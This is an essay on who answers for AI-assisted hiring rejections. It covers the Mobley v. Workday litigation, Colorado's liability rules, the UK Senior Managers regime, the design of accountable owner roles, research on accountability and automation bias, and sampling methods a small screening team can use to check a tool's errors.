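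*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the federal court for Northern California, concerns whether a supplier can be liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says companies using Workday's recruitment software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday in 2023, and the company replied that it was not his prospective employer. According to the law firm Maynard Nexsen, the court let the case continue because he had adequately alleged that Workday acted as the employers' agent, which would bring it within the discrimination laws.

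In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age-discrimination claim. The main question was whether the software had a disparate impact on people over 40, meaning that it disadvantaged them whether or not anyone intended it to. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports her view that the same evidence could answer this for all the applicants, however much weight each employer gave the recommendations. Workday has since argued that the federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. The judge rejected that argument and in July 2026 refused to let Workday appeal early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

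Human review is now central to Workday's defence. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November. In one, Workday opposes nationwide classes that it says could include millions of applicants. In the other, it asks the judge to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

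One of the stronger arguments is Workday's claim that its customers choose whether to switch the features on, because an AI that never scored an applicant cannot have discriminated against her. Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. That proves little, because most job applications end in one or the other, so the two groups of employers could have very different rejection rates and still produce the same kinds of complaint.

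The argument that recruiters make the decisions depends on how they review applications. The software may have had little effect if they open each application and form their own view, but if they work down a ranked list and stop when they have enough candidates, they may never see the people at the bottom. The court has made no findings about how recruiters used the software. If the screening team rejected older applicants disproportionately, its employer could be liable under existing law whatever happens to Workday. *Mobley* may settle whether those applicants could also sue the tool's supplier.

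Colorado's new law answers that question for claims under the state's own discrimination laws. Either the supplier or the employer can be liable, and the court must decide each one's share of the fault. If a court awarded an applicant $90,000 and found the employer twice as much at fault as the supplier, the employer would owe $60,000 and the supplier $30,000. The law does not itself let the applicant recover the full amount from either one, so if the supplier went bankrupt, she might lose that $30,000.

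The supplier is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way that the supplier intended, advertised or agreed to. A company does not count as a developer if its component was used in the tool without its actual knowledge. The company that trained the language model would therefore probably not be liable if it did not know about the screening tool, which gives it a reason not to ask how its model is used.

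The law also voids contract terms that make one party pay for the other's discrimination. Without this rule, a large supplier could make every small customer promise to cover its losses, and would have less reason to test the tool. Both parties can still buy insurance.

In Colorado, an employer can't defend itself by saying that it used an automated tool. Connecticut has barred a similar defence to discrimination claims since 1 October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Neither provision gives much help to an applicant whose rejection was careless but not discriminatory. If a Colorado employer ignored her request for human review, she could not sue under the new law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give the employer 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, unless the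 violation was knowing or repeated.

### When a named manager has to answer

All these rules put liability on organisations, but the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime also puts some liability on individuals in banks, insurers and most other regulated financial firms. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to discipline senior bankers because responsibility was spread across committees and nobody could show who was in charge of what. It has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019.

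A regulator must approve each senior manager, and the firm must write down what that person is responsible for. The firm itself must certify every year that less senior staff who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs. Separate conduct rules apply to nearly everyone else. In 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed simplifying the regime, mainly by reducing the number of approvals and the paperwork for certified staff.

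The regulator can discipline a senior manager under the "duty of responsibility" only if it proves that the firm broke a regulatory requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity involved, and that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably have been expected to take to prevent the breach. Parliament abandoned an earlier plan to make managers prove that they had taken those steps.

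This is close to the standard of reasonable care in the argument about responsibility gaps. A manager can delegate the work but must choose a suitable person and supervise them. What is reasonable depends on what the manager knew or should have known, how much time there was and how serious the risk was. A manager who measures how well a review layer works, finds it weak and strengthens it has a good defence even if an error later gets through.

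The case of Carlos Abarca comes closest to the screening team's situation. He was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank whose move to a new computer system in 2018 locked many customers out of their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620 under the regime's conduct rules, which also require reasonable steps. He had relied on the main supplier's assurance that it was ready without making sure the bank had properly tested that assurance. The case did not involve AI or the review of individual decisions, but an executive who buys a screening tool because the supplier's tests look good, and never has anyone repeat them, makes a similar mistake.

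The regime would seldom apply to the screening team, even inside a bank, because turning down a suitable job applicant does not normally break a financial rule. It would apply more readily if the four people were checking refused loans. If the executive in charge of lending moved two of three reviewers to other work, and the firm then breached its duties to customers because nobody caught the tool's errors, the regulator could ask what the executive knew about the remaining reviewer's catch rate before moving the others. After Abarca's case, citing the supplier's assurance that the tool was accurate would be a poor answer.

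It is less clear how much checking would be enough. The Financial Conduct Authority has said that the existing regime covers AI, and has not created a separate senior role for it. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the authority to explain, by the end of the year, what level of assurance it expects from senior managers whose firms use AI. Without that guidance, managers have to guess whether a supplier's certificate, a monthly sample or a full second reading would count as reasonable steps.

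## Naming one accountable person and giving them the means to act

Most employers outside regulated finance don't have to name a manager as the accountable owner of a class of decisions, but many choose to. The owner must answer for those decisions and have the authority to change or stop them. Naming an owner is quick, but giving them authority is harder because somebody else may have to give it up. The owner also needs time, which the employer may have just cut.

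### Ways to assign a decision

Many organisations use a responsibility chart, often called a RACI chart after its four roles. For each task, the people who do the work are responsible, one person is accountable for the result, some people are consulted beforehand and others are informed afterwards. The screening team's chart might look like this:

| Task | Executive | Team leader | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
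| Choose the tool | Accountable and responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| Set the score for "reject" | Informed | Accountable and responsible | Consulted |
| Check the rejections | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
| Decide how many people check | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |

The last two rows conflict. The leader answers for the checking, but the executive decides how many people do it and only tells him the result. A chart can expose such conflicts but does not resolve them. It can also hide the loss of a review layer. If the employer cut the leader's post and made the reader both responsible and accountable for checking, every task would still have an owner, but nobody would check her work.

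A simpler arrangement, best known from Apple, is to name a directly responsible individual who answers for one outcome. *AI Organizations Without Managers* (Lin, 2026) describes its use at a payments company, evidently Block, that cut nearly 40% of its staff, abolished formal titles and reduced management to two or three layers. Directly responsible individuals there own results that customers experience, and they assemble and disband teams as needed. This suits a flat organisation because it doesn't depend on a chain of managers, but it also means no manager routinely looks at the owner's decisions. Lin gives no evidence of how well it has worked. The choice of outcome also matters, because someone who owns "filling vacancies" could meet every target while the screening team misses 20 suitable people a month. Rejected applicants are not customers, and the vacancies still get filled.

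A committee can combine legal, technical and hiring knowledge, and it keeps working when one member is away. But a committee that meets monthly can only set the rules for screening. It can't stop a faulty update between meetings, when 800 rejections go out. Each member can also say that the others agreed. If job cuts remove the only member who understood the tool, the committee can keep approving it.

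A qualified person who signs off on a decision stakes their professional standing on it. An engineer who signs a bridge design answers to a professional body as well as to her employer, so she has a standard that the employer didn't write and a reason to refuse to sign a design that falls short of it. Recruiters rarely answer to such a body. Organizations that cut other layers of review tend to keep sign-off, so the last signatory may get more cases than she can read, as Cigna's doctors apparently did.

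Any arrangement an employer chooses can fail in ordinary ways. If the heads of personnel and IT both own the screening tool, each may assume the other has tested the latest update. If the only owner takes five weeks' leave a year and has no deputy, the team sends about 920 rejections while nobody has the authority to stop the tool. A deputy who takes over all the owner's powers on stated dates solves this without creating two owners.

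A less obvious failure is to name an owner for the tool but not for the decisions. An IT manager might keep the software running all month and count that as a success, even though it wrongly rejected 50 people. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) separates the power to run or shut down an AI agent from the agent's mandate, which is its authority to act for someone. A supplier may hold the first while its customer holds the second. The screening team's leader therefore doesn't need access to the supplier's servers, as long as he can order his team to stop acting on "reject" marks.

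*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) uses the term "responsibility anchor" for a person or role with formal authority to accept or reject the risk that remains after everyone has done their work. On the screening team, that person would decide whether missing 20 suitable people a month is acceptable. The IT manager probably wouldn't see this as their decision, and the reader has no power to make it.

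### What the owner needs

A manager who can't change a decision can still explain it to an applicant. But it would be unfair to blame him for it, and he can't prevent the next mistake. An owner needs five things:

- authority to stop the whole class of decisions, as well as to reverse a single one;
- access to the evidence, including the original applications and the supplier's test results;
- time to examine that evidence;
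- competence, which means knowing both the job and the tool's weaknesses;
- protection from punishment for objecting.

An accountable person needs all of the means to act, because having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another. A leader who can stop the tool but sees only its summaries won't know when to stop it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about software, listing authority, access, tools and time as separate requirements. If someone's responsibility exceeds their control, the organisation can either supply what the person lacks or move the responsibility to whoever already has it. For the screening team, the executive either lets the leader decide how many people check rejections or becomes accountable for the checking.

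Small employers may find this hard, because the owner usually has another job. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which is about small and medium-sized companies, still says that an organisation must give its reviewers time, criteria, evidence, training and authority to reject an output. Without these, it warns, reviewers become "liability buffers for poorly designed systems".

Neither of those lists includes protection, but an owner who is afraid to act can make little use of the other four. If the leader pauses the tool for a week, hiring managers notice the delay at once, but nobody at the company meets the suitable applicants he saved from rejection. A study by the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin, described in TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice*, found that managers penalised workers for ignoring AI advice even when the workers knew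 better. An owner who expects to be penalised will probably wait for stronger evidence than he should need.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a deeper reason for these requirements in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They ask when people control a system well enough to be responsible for what it does, starting from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility for ordinary actions. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see that a stranger in the street needs help and still be unable to go out, so what she does doesn't respond to a reason she recognises.

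Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the first condition into "tracking". A system, including the people who work in it, must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. It must also respond to the facts, and here they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would happen if the facts were different. For the screening team, this gives two tests:

- if an applicant were suitable, the team and its tool would advance her;
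- if she were unsuitable, they would reject her.

Both have to hold for a wide range of applications, including kinds the tool has not processed before. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The screening tool has the same fault if it would have advanced the inventory lead had she called herself a "stock controller", because it is then tracking her wording instead of her experience. The system also includes human readers, who can correct this if they open the original application. No real system passes every time, so somebody has to decide how reliable it must be.

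The definition leaves open whose reasons count. They could be the operator's, the designer's or a legislator's. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an AI agent can follow the immediate reasons perfectly and fail the more distant ones. For example, the tool might apply the leader's cut-off exactly but defeat the employer's purpose of interviewing suitable people.

The second condition, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and be suitably placed to bear moral responsibility for it. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice, as it can for the driver who has a seizure at the wheel. Here, that choice could be the executive's decision about how much time the reader has for each application. But an executive who never learned what the tool gets wrong lacks the understanding that tracing requires.

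Naming an owner meets neither condition by itself. Tracking depends mainly on authority, evidence and time, because a system can't respond to the owner's reasons if he never sees the problem or can't act on it. It also depends on protecting the owner, because one who knows that the tool is failing but fears for his job is in much the same position as the person with agoraphobia. Tracing depends mainly on the owner being competent and knowing that others may hold him to account.

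The two conditions are too general to use as a checklist. *Meaningful human control* (2021) tries to turn them into practical properties of a system. One is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. A system that meets both conditions can still serve a bad goal. If the leader wanted to hire only people who resembled the current staff, a well-controlled tool would help him do it.

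### An assignment for the screening team

The employer could make the team leader the accountable owner with a single paragraph, using an invented name for him and his deputy:

> From 1 January, Peter Nolan answers for every rejection of an applicant whom the screening tool has scored. He may pause all rejections without asking anyone, change the cut-off score for rejection, and bring either former reader back to checking for up to two days a week. He can open every original application and every reader's decision, and our contract requires the supplier to send him its test results and notice of each update. We have moved his budget reports to a colleague to give him five hours a week for this work. Before he starts, the supplier will train him on the tool's known errors, and he will judge 50 applications without seeing its scores. Every quarter, the head of internal audit will choose some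 decisions and ask him how he and his team reached them. Nobody may hold a pause, or the delay it causes, against him in his appraisal or pay. An executive who overrules a pause must do so in writing and then answers for the rejections that follow. If Nolan reports that he lacks the time or staff to do this properly, the executive must supply them within ten working days or take over as the accountable person. When he is away, Ruth Baker has all these powers and duties.

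This covers all five requirements, and the penultimate sentence lets the employer choose between repairing the role and moving the responsibility. Much of the paragraph deals with what other people must do, because putting a name on a chart doesn't settle that. The executive may object to giving up control of two people's time, which is reasonable if the two people's other work is more important, but then the executive should be accountable for the result.

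The five hours are a guess. They would give Nolan about 21 hours a month, enough to spend ten minutes on each of 120 applications if he did nothing else in that time. He could not reread all 800, so he would still depend on the reader and on some way of choosing which cases to examine.

### Whether being held accountable improves judgement

It is fairer to question an owner who has these powers. The evidence is mixed on whether expecting to be questioned makes people more careful. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on how accountability affects judgements and choices and found that whether it helps depends on the details. People think more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know and who cares about accuracy and how they reached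 their decision.

Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. For accountability to help, people also need to respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. If the reader knows that the executive loves the tool, it is easiest for her to agree with the tool. If the executive asks for her reasons only after a complaint, she is likely to defend the rejection. An auditor comes closer to the conditions that help if she hasn't revealed her view of the tool and has told the reader in advance that she will ask about some cases.

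Being asked about the process has advantages over being judged by results. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, discuss both for American intelligence analysts, whose predictions can fail through bad luck. They use a simple model in which an employee's output *y* is the sum of effort *a* and chance *e*, and pay *w* is a salary *s* plus a bonus at rate *b*:

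*y* = *a* + *e*

*w* = *s* + *by*

The more chance affects the output, the more a cautious employee will want *b* to be zero. In screening, for example, a reader who catches 60% of wrong rejections on average would catch between 24 and 36 of the 50 in about 94% of months, assuming the errors are independent. Catching 25 in a month would therefore be poor evidence that she had become careless, even if the employer somehow knew the figure.

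Employees can also manipulate results. Tetlock and Mellers cite division managers at the food company Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. The managers adjusted the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance, at a cost to the company. But process accountability can become a formality. A reader judged by whether she opened each file can meet that standard without reading any of them carefully. People who distrust an organisation therefore tend to demand accountability for results, and Tetlock and Mellers suggest experimenting with mixtures of process and outcome accountability.

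They also warn that either kind of accountability may change which mistakes people make without making them any better at telling good cases from bad. Suppose the reader catches 30 of the 50 wrong rejections and wrongly advances 38 of the 750 unsuitable applicants. If her employer blames her only for the wrong rejections she misses, she can lower her bar for advancing applicants and catch 40. Under the standard model of such judgements, she would then wrongly advance about 109. Her employer may prefer that result, but she would be no better at judging applications.

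Experiments on automation bias have had conflicting results. In a flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students checked the automation more and made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In another experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify friends and enemies with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but not if they were accountable.

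Professional pilots responded differently when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested them. The pilots, who were trained on highly automated cockpits, flew simulated scenarios in which the automation could mislead them. Making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because they already felt as accountable as the experiment could make them. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only after the experiment, and it doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, since conscientious pilots may be more likely to do both.

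*Check the box!*, by Kupfer and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to the screening team's work. In it, 93 people, mostly psychology students, used an AI dashboard to help them choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated a third because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister", much as the screening tool does not recognise "inventory lead". The researchers told one group that they were legally obliged to verify the assessments, were responsible for the selection and would have to explain their reasoning. They warned a second group that similar systems make errors, and gave a control group neither message.

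The first group felt more responsible, averaging 3.5 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6 in the control group. But they did not check significantly more, and their choices were no better. The warned group did some extra checking, opening an average of 15 detailed pages for the first job, compared with 8 in the control group. Their choices were also no better, although they rated their own decisions more highly.

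This is discouraging for an employer that hopes to improve review by telling people they are responsible, but the study is a weak test of an accountable owner. All the groups already chose more than four of the five right applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. The students had nothing at stake, and the researchers never asked them to justify their choices. People who checked more did choose better, so the difficulty may be getting people to check enough.

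What an organisation calls its AI can also affect who feels accountable. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in personnel and finance, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. In an experiment that followed, 813 managers had 20 minutes to find errors in up to five documents. Managers in the same field reviewed the same documents, but each was told that the drafter was an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex.

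The labels made no significant difference overall. But among managers whose organisations already put AI on their organisation chart, the "AI employee" label lowered a combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms from 0.44 to about 0.37. These managers also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. Even when unnecessary requests for a further review carried a penalty, the label raised such requests by 22 points, from a base of 50%. The human label had no comparable effect.

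If 23% of the 813 came from such organisations, these results rest on fewer than 200 managers split among three groups, so they need repeating. They still give employers a reason not to put an AI agent on an organisation chart as though it could be responsible for anything. Wiles and colleagues suggest pairing each agent with a person who is ultimately responsible, but did not test whether this restores careful checking. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered experiment due to run until December 2027, examines how accountability for an AI tool's errors affects people's use of its advice.

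### An owner or a scapegoat

Critics can fairly object that a named accountable owner is a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. An executive can cut the readers, write "Peter Nolan" on the chart and dismiss him when a newspaper finds the inventory lead. Naming Nolan makes him easier to blame than when nobody knew who was in charge. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) raises the same concern about executives, warning that a focus on them can become a reason to concentrate blame on one of them when suppliers, boards and specialists also had control.

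Naming no one is a poor solution, because the parties involved can then keep referring the applicant to one another. In the experiments with teams of AI agents, making every agent responsible for safety worked less well than appointing one with the power to change any file. A scapegoat lacks this kind of power, and an outsider can look for evidence that the named person has it before anything goes wrong.

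People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* suggests asking whether the named person has ever overruled the AI. The screening team's tool makes about 50 wrong rejections a month, so a year without a single reversal there would be damning. A year without a pause is harder to interpret, since the tool may not have needed one. To test whether Nolan can pause the tool, the employer could hold a drill in which he orders a pause without warning and somebody measures how long rejections continue to go out. If the supplier's account manager or the executive has to approve the pause first, Nolan doesn't actually have the authority he was assigned.

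It would also help to know what happened to previous owners who objected. If the last one paused the tool and then received a poor appraisal, Nolan has little reason to trust the promise of protection. An interviewer could ask him which applicants the tool tends to misjudge, when he last read an original application and what he would do if the supplier changed the model tomorrow. A real owner should have specific answers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* proposes such interviews to check whether a capable and informed person is accountable for a system's decisions.

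After a failure, who else has to answer for it is the best evidence of whether the named person is a scapegoat. Suppose Nolan had asked for a second reader in March, the executive had refused, and the only reader had then missed the inventory lead's application in April. An inquiry that questioned only Nolan would be treating him as a scapegoat, even if he had broad powers on paper. A fair inquiry would also ask the executive about the refusal. It could still criticise Nolan for not pausing the tool if he had the authority and good reason to do so.

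## How a small team can check decisions without a full second layer

Suppose the executive refuses Peter Nolan's request for a second reader because the two former readers are doing work the company needs more. Nolan is still accountable for the rejections, so he has to find other ways to catch the tool's errors.

In a small team, the person who sets up a tool often also uses it and checks its results. Nolan chose the cut-off score, so when he looks through the rejections he is partly checking his own work. The four colleagues also depend on one another every day, which makes it awkward for the reader to say that Nolan's cut-off rejects good applicants. Nobody covers for her, so if she is ill for a fortnight, about 370 rejections either wait or go out unread. She also couldn't keep up if applications doubled, though the tool could process them at little extra cost.

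### Three minutes for each rejection

If the reader has 40 hours a month for checking, she can spend three minutes on each of the 800 rejections. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that court staff typically spend about four minutes on a default judgment, a ruling against someone who never responded to a claim. At four minutes each, the rejections would take her 53 hours, and at ten minutes each they would take 133.

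Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a formula from search theory to relate checking time to results. The chance of finding an error within *t* minutes is:

1 − e^(−*t*/*κ*)

Here *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error when there is one. If the reader catches 60% of wrong rejections in three minutes each, *κ* is about 3.3 minutes. If applications doubled, she would have 90 seconds for each and would catch about 37%, missing 63 of 100 wrong rejections a month, compared with 20 of 50 now. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that she searches at a steady pace and that all errors are equally hard to find.

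Software teams have the same problem, because AI agents produce code faster than people can check it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Some 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant.

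Most respondents objected to submitters who left the explaining and testing to the reviewer, not to AI itself. About 65% were more likely to postpone or skip a change with a vague, AI-generated description, and 51% were more likely to do so when a change altered the software's behaviour without tests. One wrote that it feels unfair "if it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour." Rahman and colleagues call this transferred work "reviewability debt".

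The survey relies on people's own accounts and did not time anyone's work. But it cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

Nolan can ask the supplier to show, for each rejection, which requirement the applicant supposedly fails. For the inventory lead, that would be stock control, and the screening reader could look for it straight away. The reader would still need the full application, in case the stated reason was wrong. Nolan could also limit the queue, as some of the survey's respondents wanted to do for AI-written code. If a fair reading takes four minutes, the team can release 600 rejections a month, and the rest have to wait unless somebody finds more hours.

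### Sorting decisions by harm

Three minutes is an average, and some decisions deserve more. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose automating low-risk actions, having a person confirm medium-risk ones, and verifying high-risk ones independently. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, bases a more detailed scheme for software security on how much harm a mistake would do, whether a person has time to review the action, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could manipulate the inputs. Ghanem gives the most weight to whether someone can undo the action, because a mistake then has a cost but isn't permanent.

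The screening team might sort its decisions like this:

| Decision | If it is wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Advance an applicant | The team wastes an interview | The interview itself |
| Reject an outside applicant while the vacancy is open | The team can still reinstate her | One reader, plus a random sample |
| Reject an employee who will be redundant without a new post | The employee loses their job | Two readers who judge separately |
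| Change the cut-off or install a new version of the tool | Hundreds of applicants a month may suffer | A test on old applications and approval from someone other than Nolan |

If 40 of the 800 rejections concern employees facing redundancy, a second reading at ten minutes each would take less than seven hours a month. Nolan's deputy, Ruth Baker, might manage that.

Sorting fails when a harmful mistake ends up in a low tier. Yorke points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. The tool's own score is a poor way to choose them. The tool scored the inventory lead low because it misread her job title, so sorting by score would put her among the obvious rejections.

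A separate measure of risk can work much better. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), reviewing the 5% of decisions with the highest estimated bias uncovered 55% of the candidates harmed by bias, compared with 6% when reviewing a random 5%. If Nolan could rank wrong rejections that well, 40 readings would find 27 or 28 of the 50, nearly as many as the reader finds in 800. But a ranking designed to find bias may put a rejection caused by a misread job title near the bottom.

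Reviewing some unflagged cases is therefore worth the time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated errors in US food-benefit payments. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met the accuracy target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 met it by adding ordinary review.

Nolan can also make some decisions easier to reverse by delaying them. If the team holds each rejection letter for ten working days, a check in the second week can still help the applicant. The team can also hold the letters while the reader is ill. Applicants wait longer for answers, which is hard on people looking for work. The delay doesn't help if the hiring manager has already filled the post, so the team has to finish its checks before then or the manager has to keep an interview slot free.

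### What auditors do in small organisations

Auditors have long dealt with organisations that have too few people for proper checks. Their usual safeguard is separation of duties, which divides a task so that nobody who makes a mistake or commits fraud can also conceal it. PCAOB's *An Audit of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2009), staff guidance from the body that oversees auditors of US public companies, describes the usual division, in which different people authorise transactions, record them, reconcile the records and look after the assets. In the screening team, the person who sets the cut-off would not check the rejections, and the person who checks them would not measure how good the checking is.

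US federal agencies follow the Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). If an agency has too few staff to separate duties, the standards require its managers to design alternative controls, often called compensating controls. The PCAOB guidance gives the example of an office-furnishings company where one employee has access to both a locked storeroom and its inventory records. A manager makes spot-checks and compares the results with the main accounts, which the software prevents that employee from changing. Everything in the storeroom also goes into the year-end count.

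A small team can partly separate duties, according to *Think you're too small to segregate duties?* (Washington State Auditor's Office, 2021). For example, a city with a single accountant can ask the mayor, a qualified council member or a paid contractor to review the accountant's work.

Nolan can adopt most of this. He could keep control of the cut-off but lose the ability to edit the reader's decisions, and someone outside the team could choose which rejections to spot-check. Only the top tiers, such as redundancies and changes to the tool, would get full separation. After an outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to its live systems, but a small team may not have a qualified peer for every change.

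Compensating controls usually act after the event, when putting things right costs more. For this reason, the University of Florida's *Compensating Controls* calls them a "last resort" and tells departments not to use them in place of separating duties when they have enough staff. A company of four people can reasonably say it is too small to separate duties, but an employer with thousands of staff that moved two readers to other work has a weaker case.

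Auditing is also an imperfect model because auditors can usually compare two records. If parts are missing from the storeroom, the count won't match the ledger. A wrongly rejected application creates no such mismatch, so somebody has to read it again to find the error.

That person is ideally an outsider, because reviewers are more objective when they aren't responsible for the work, as GAO notes. Nolan could pay a retired recruiter for a day a month, or he could arrange a swap with another small team. Each team would read 40 of the other's rejections without seeing the tool's marks, which would take less than seven hours a month. The teams might go easy on each other, since one that reports many errors can expect the same in return. They may also know too little about each other's vacancies. Swapping within one company avoids sending applicants' personal data to another firm. A second AI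 tool would be cheaper still, but it may repeat the first one's mistakes.

### What a random sample can show

A random sample is a poor way to find individual applicants who were wrongly rejected. In 40 hours, the reader could spend ten minutes on each of 240 rejections, but a random 240 would contain, on average, only 15 of the 50 wrong ones. She already catches 30 by reading all 800 at three minutes each. Ghanem offers, as a hypothesis to test, that checking a sample catches more errors than approving every case when volumes are high. For the screening team, this could be true only if the reader caught fewer than 30% of the errors in the full pile. A rate that low is plausible for reviewers who sign off cases in a second or two, but less so for one who has three minutes per case.

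Samples are much better for measuring how often errors occur. If a share *p* of cases is wrong, the chance of drawing at least one wrong case among *n* random ones is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 50 wrong rejections in 800, *p* is 6.25%, and a sample of 47 cases gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that the person reading the sample recognises every error. If Nolan recognised only 60% of them, 47 cases would give him an 83% chance, and he would need 79 to reach 95%.

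Nolan already knows that the tool makes mistakes, but he also wants to know which ones the reader misses. She misses errors in 20 of the 800 applications, or 2.5%, so he needs to check about 120 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. At ten minutes each, the checks would take 20 of the 21 hours a month he has for this work. He should judge each application before looking at the tool's mark or the reader's decision, and then compare all three.

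Even 120 cases give only a rough error rate. If the tool was wrong in seven of them, the best estimate would be 5.8%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 12%, or roughly 20 to 90 wrong rejections a month.

If Nolan finds no errors in *n* cases, he can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. For 47 cases, the limit is 6.4%, or 51 mistaken rejections out of 800 a month, so finding no errors in 47 cases doesn't rule out the tool's actual error rate. He would need 300 cases without an error to lower the limit to 1%, or eight mistaken rejections a month.

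Lijo uses this rule to work out when a team could stop checking. Suppose an error that gets through costs *L* minutes and one that the reviewer finds takes *R* minutes to fix. In Lijo's model, checking is worthwhile if the error rate is above:

*κ* / (*L* − *R*)

If it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten to fix it and 600 to deal with one that gets through, the threshold is about 0.85%. To show that a tool's error rate is below this, a team would have to check 352 outputs and find every one correct. The team would need to start again whenever the supplier changed the tool.

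The screening tool is far above that threshold. With the same five minutes, checking is worthwhile under the formula if the loss from a missed error is at least 80 minutes greater than the loss from one the reader corrects. The employer may lose less than that, since the tool advances 200 other people, but the inventory lead loses much more. Whether the formula supports checking therefore depends on whether the employer counts the inventory lead's loss.

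Nolan may want to choose some cases deliberately, such as when the team starts recruiting for a new kind of job. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives auditors wide discretion over what to examine but recommends choosing a portion at random, either overall or within each unit of the organisation, so that they can follow trends. If one rejection in 20 is for a warehouse job, a random sample of 120 rejections would include only about six of them. Nolan could draw 30 warehouse rejections instead, as long as he gives them less weight when he calculates the overall error rate.

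### Testing the reader with planted errors

Finding no errors in a sample doesn't show that the reader is doing her job. The PCAOB guidance warns auditors not to infer that a control works just because they found no errors in the accounts. The tool may have made few errors that month, and she may have approved everything unread. To measure her catch rate, someone has to put a known number of errors into the decisions she reviews.

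For example, Baker could take 20 old applications from people who turned out to be suitable, change the names and dates, mark them "reject" and mix them in with the month's 800. The reader should know that this happens, but not when or with which applications. Baker removes the test applications afterwards so that nobody sends out interview invitations for them. At three minutes each, they take the reader an extra hour a month, plus the time needed to prepare them.

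If the reader catches 12 of the 20 planted errors, her measured catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%. She might miss nearly two-thirds of errors or fewer than a fifth, so it would be unfair to discipline her over one month's result. If Baker planted 20 errors a month for five months and she caught 60 of the 100, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 70%. In a team of four, though, she may soon learn to recognise the errors Baker plants.

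Airport software routinely inserts images of weapons and bombs into X-rays of real luggage to keep security officers alert and to identify those who miss too many. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require this, but that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective.

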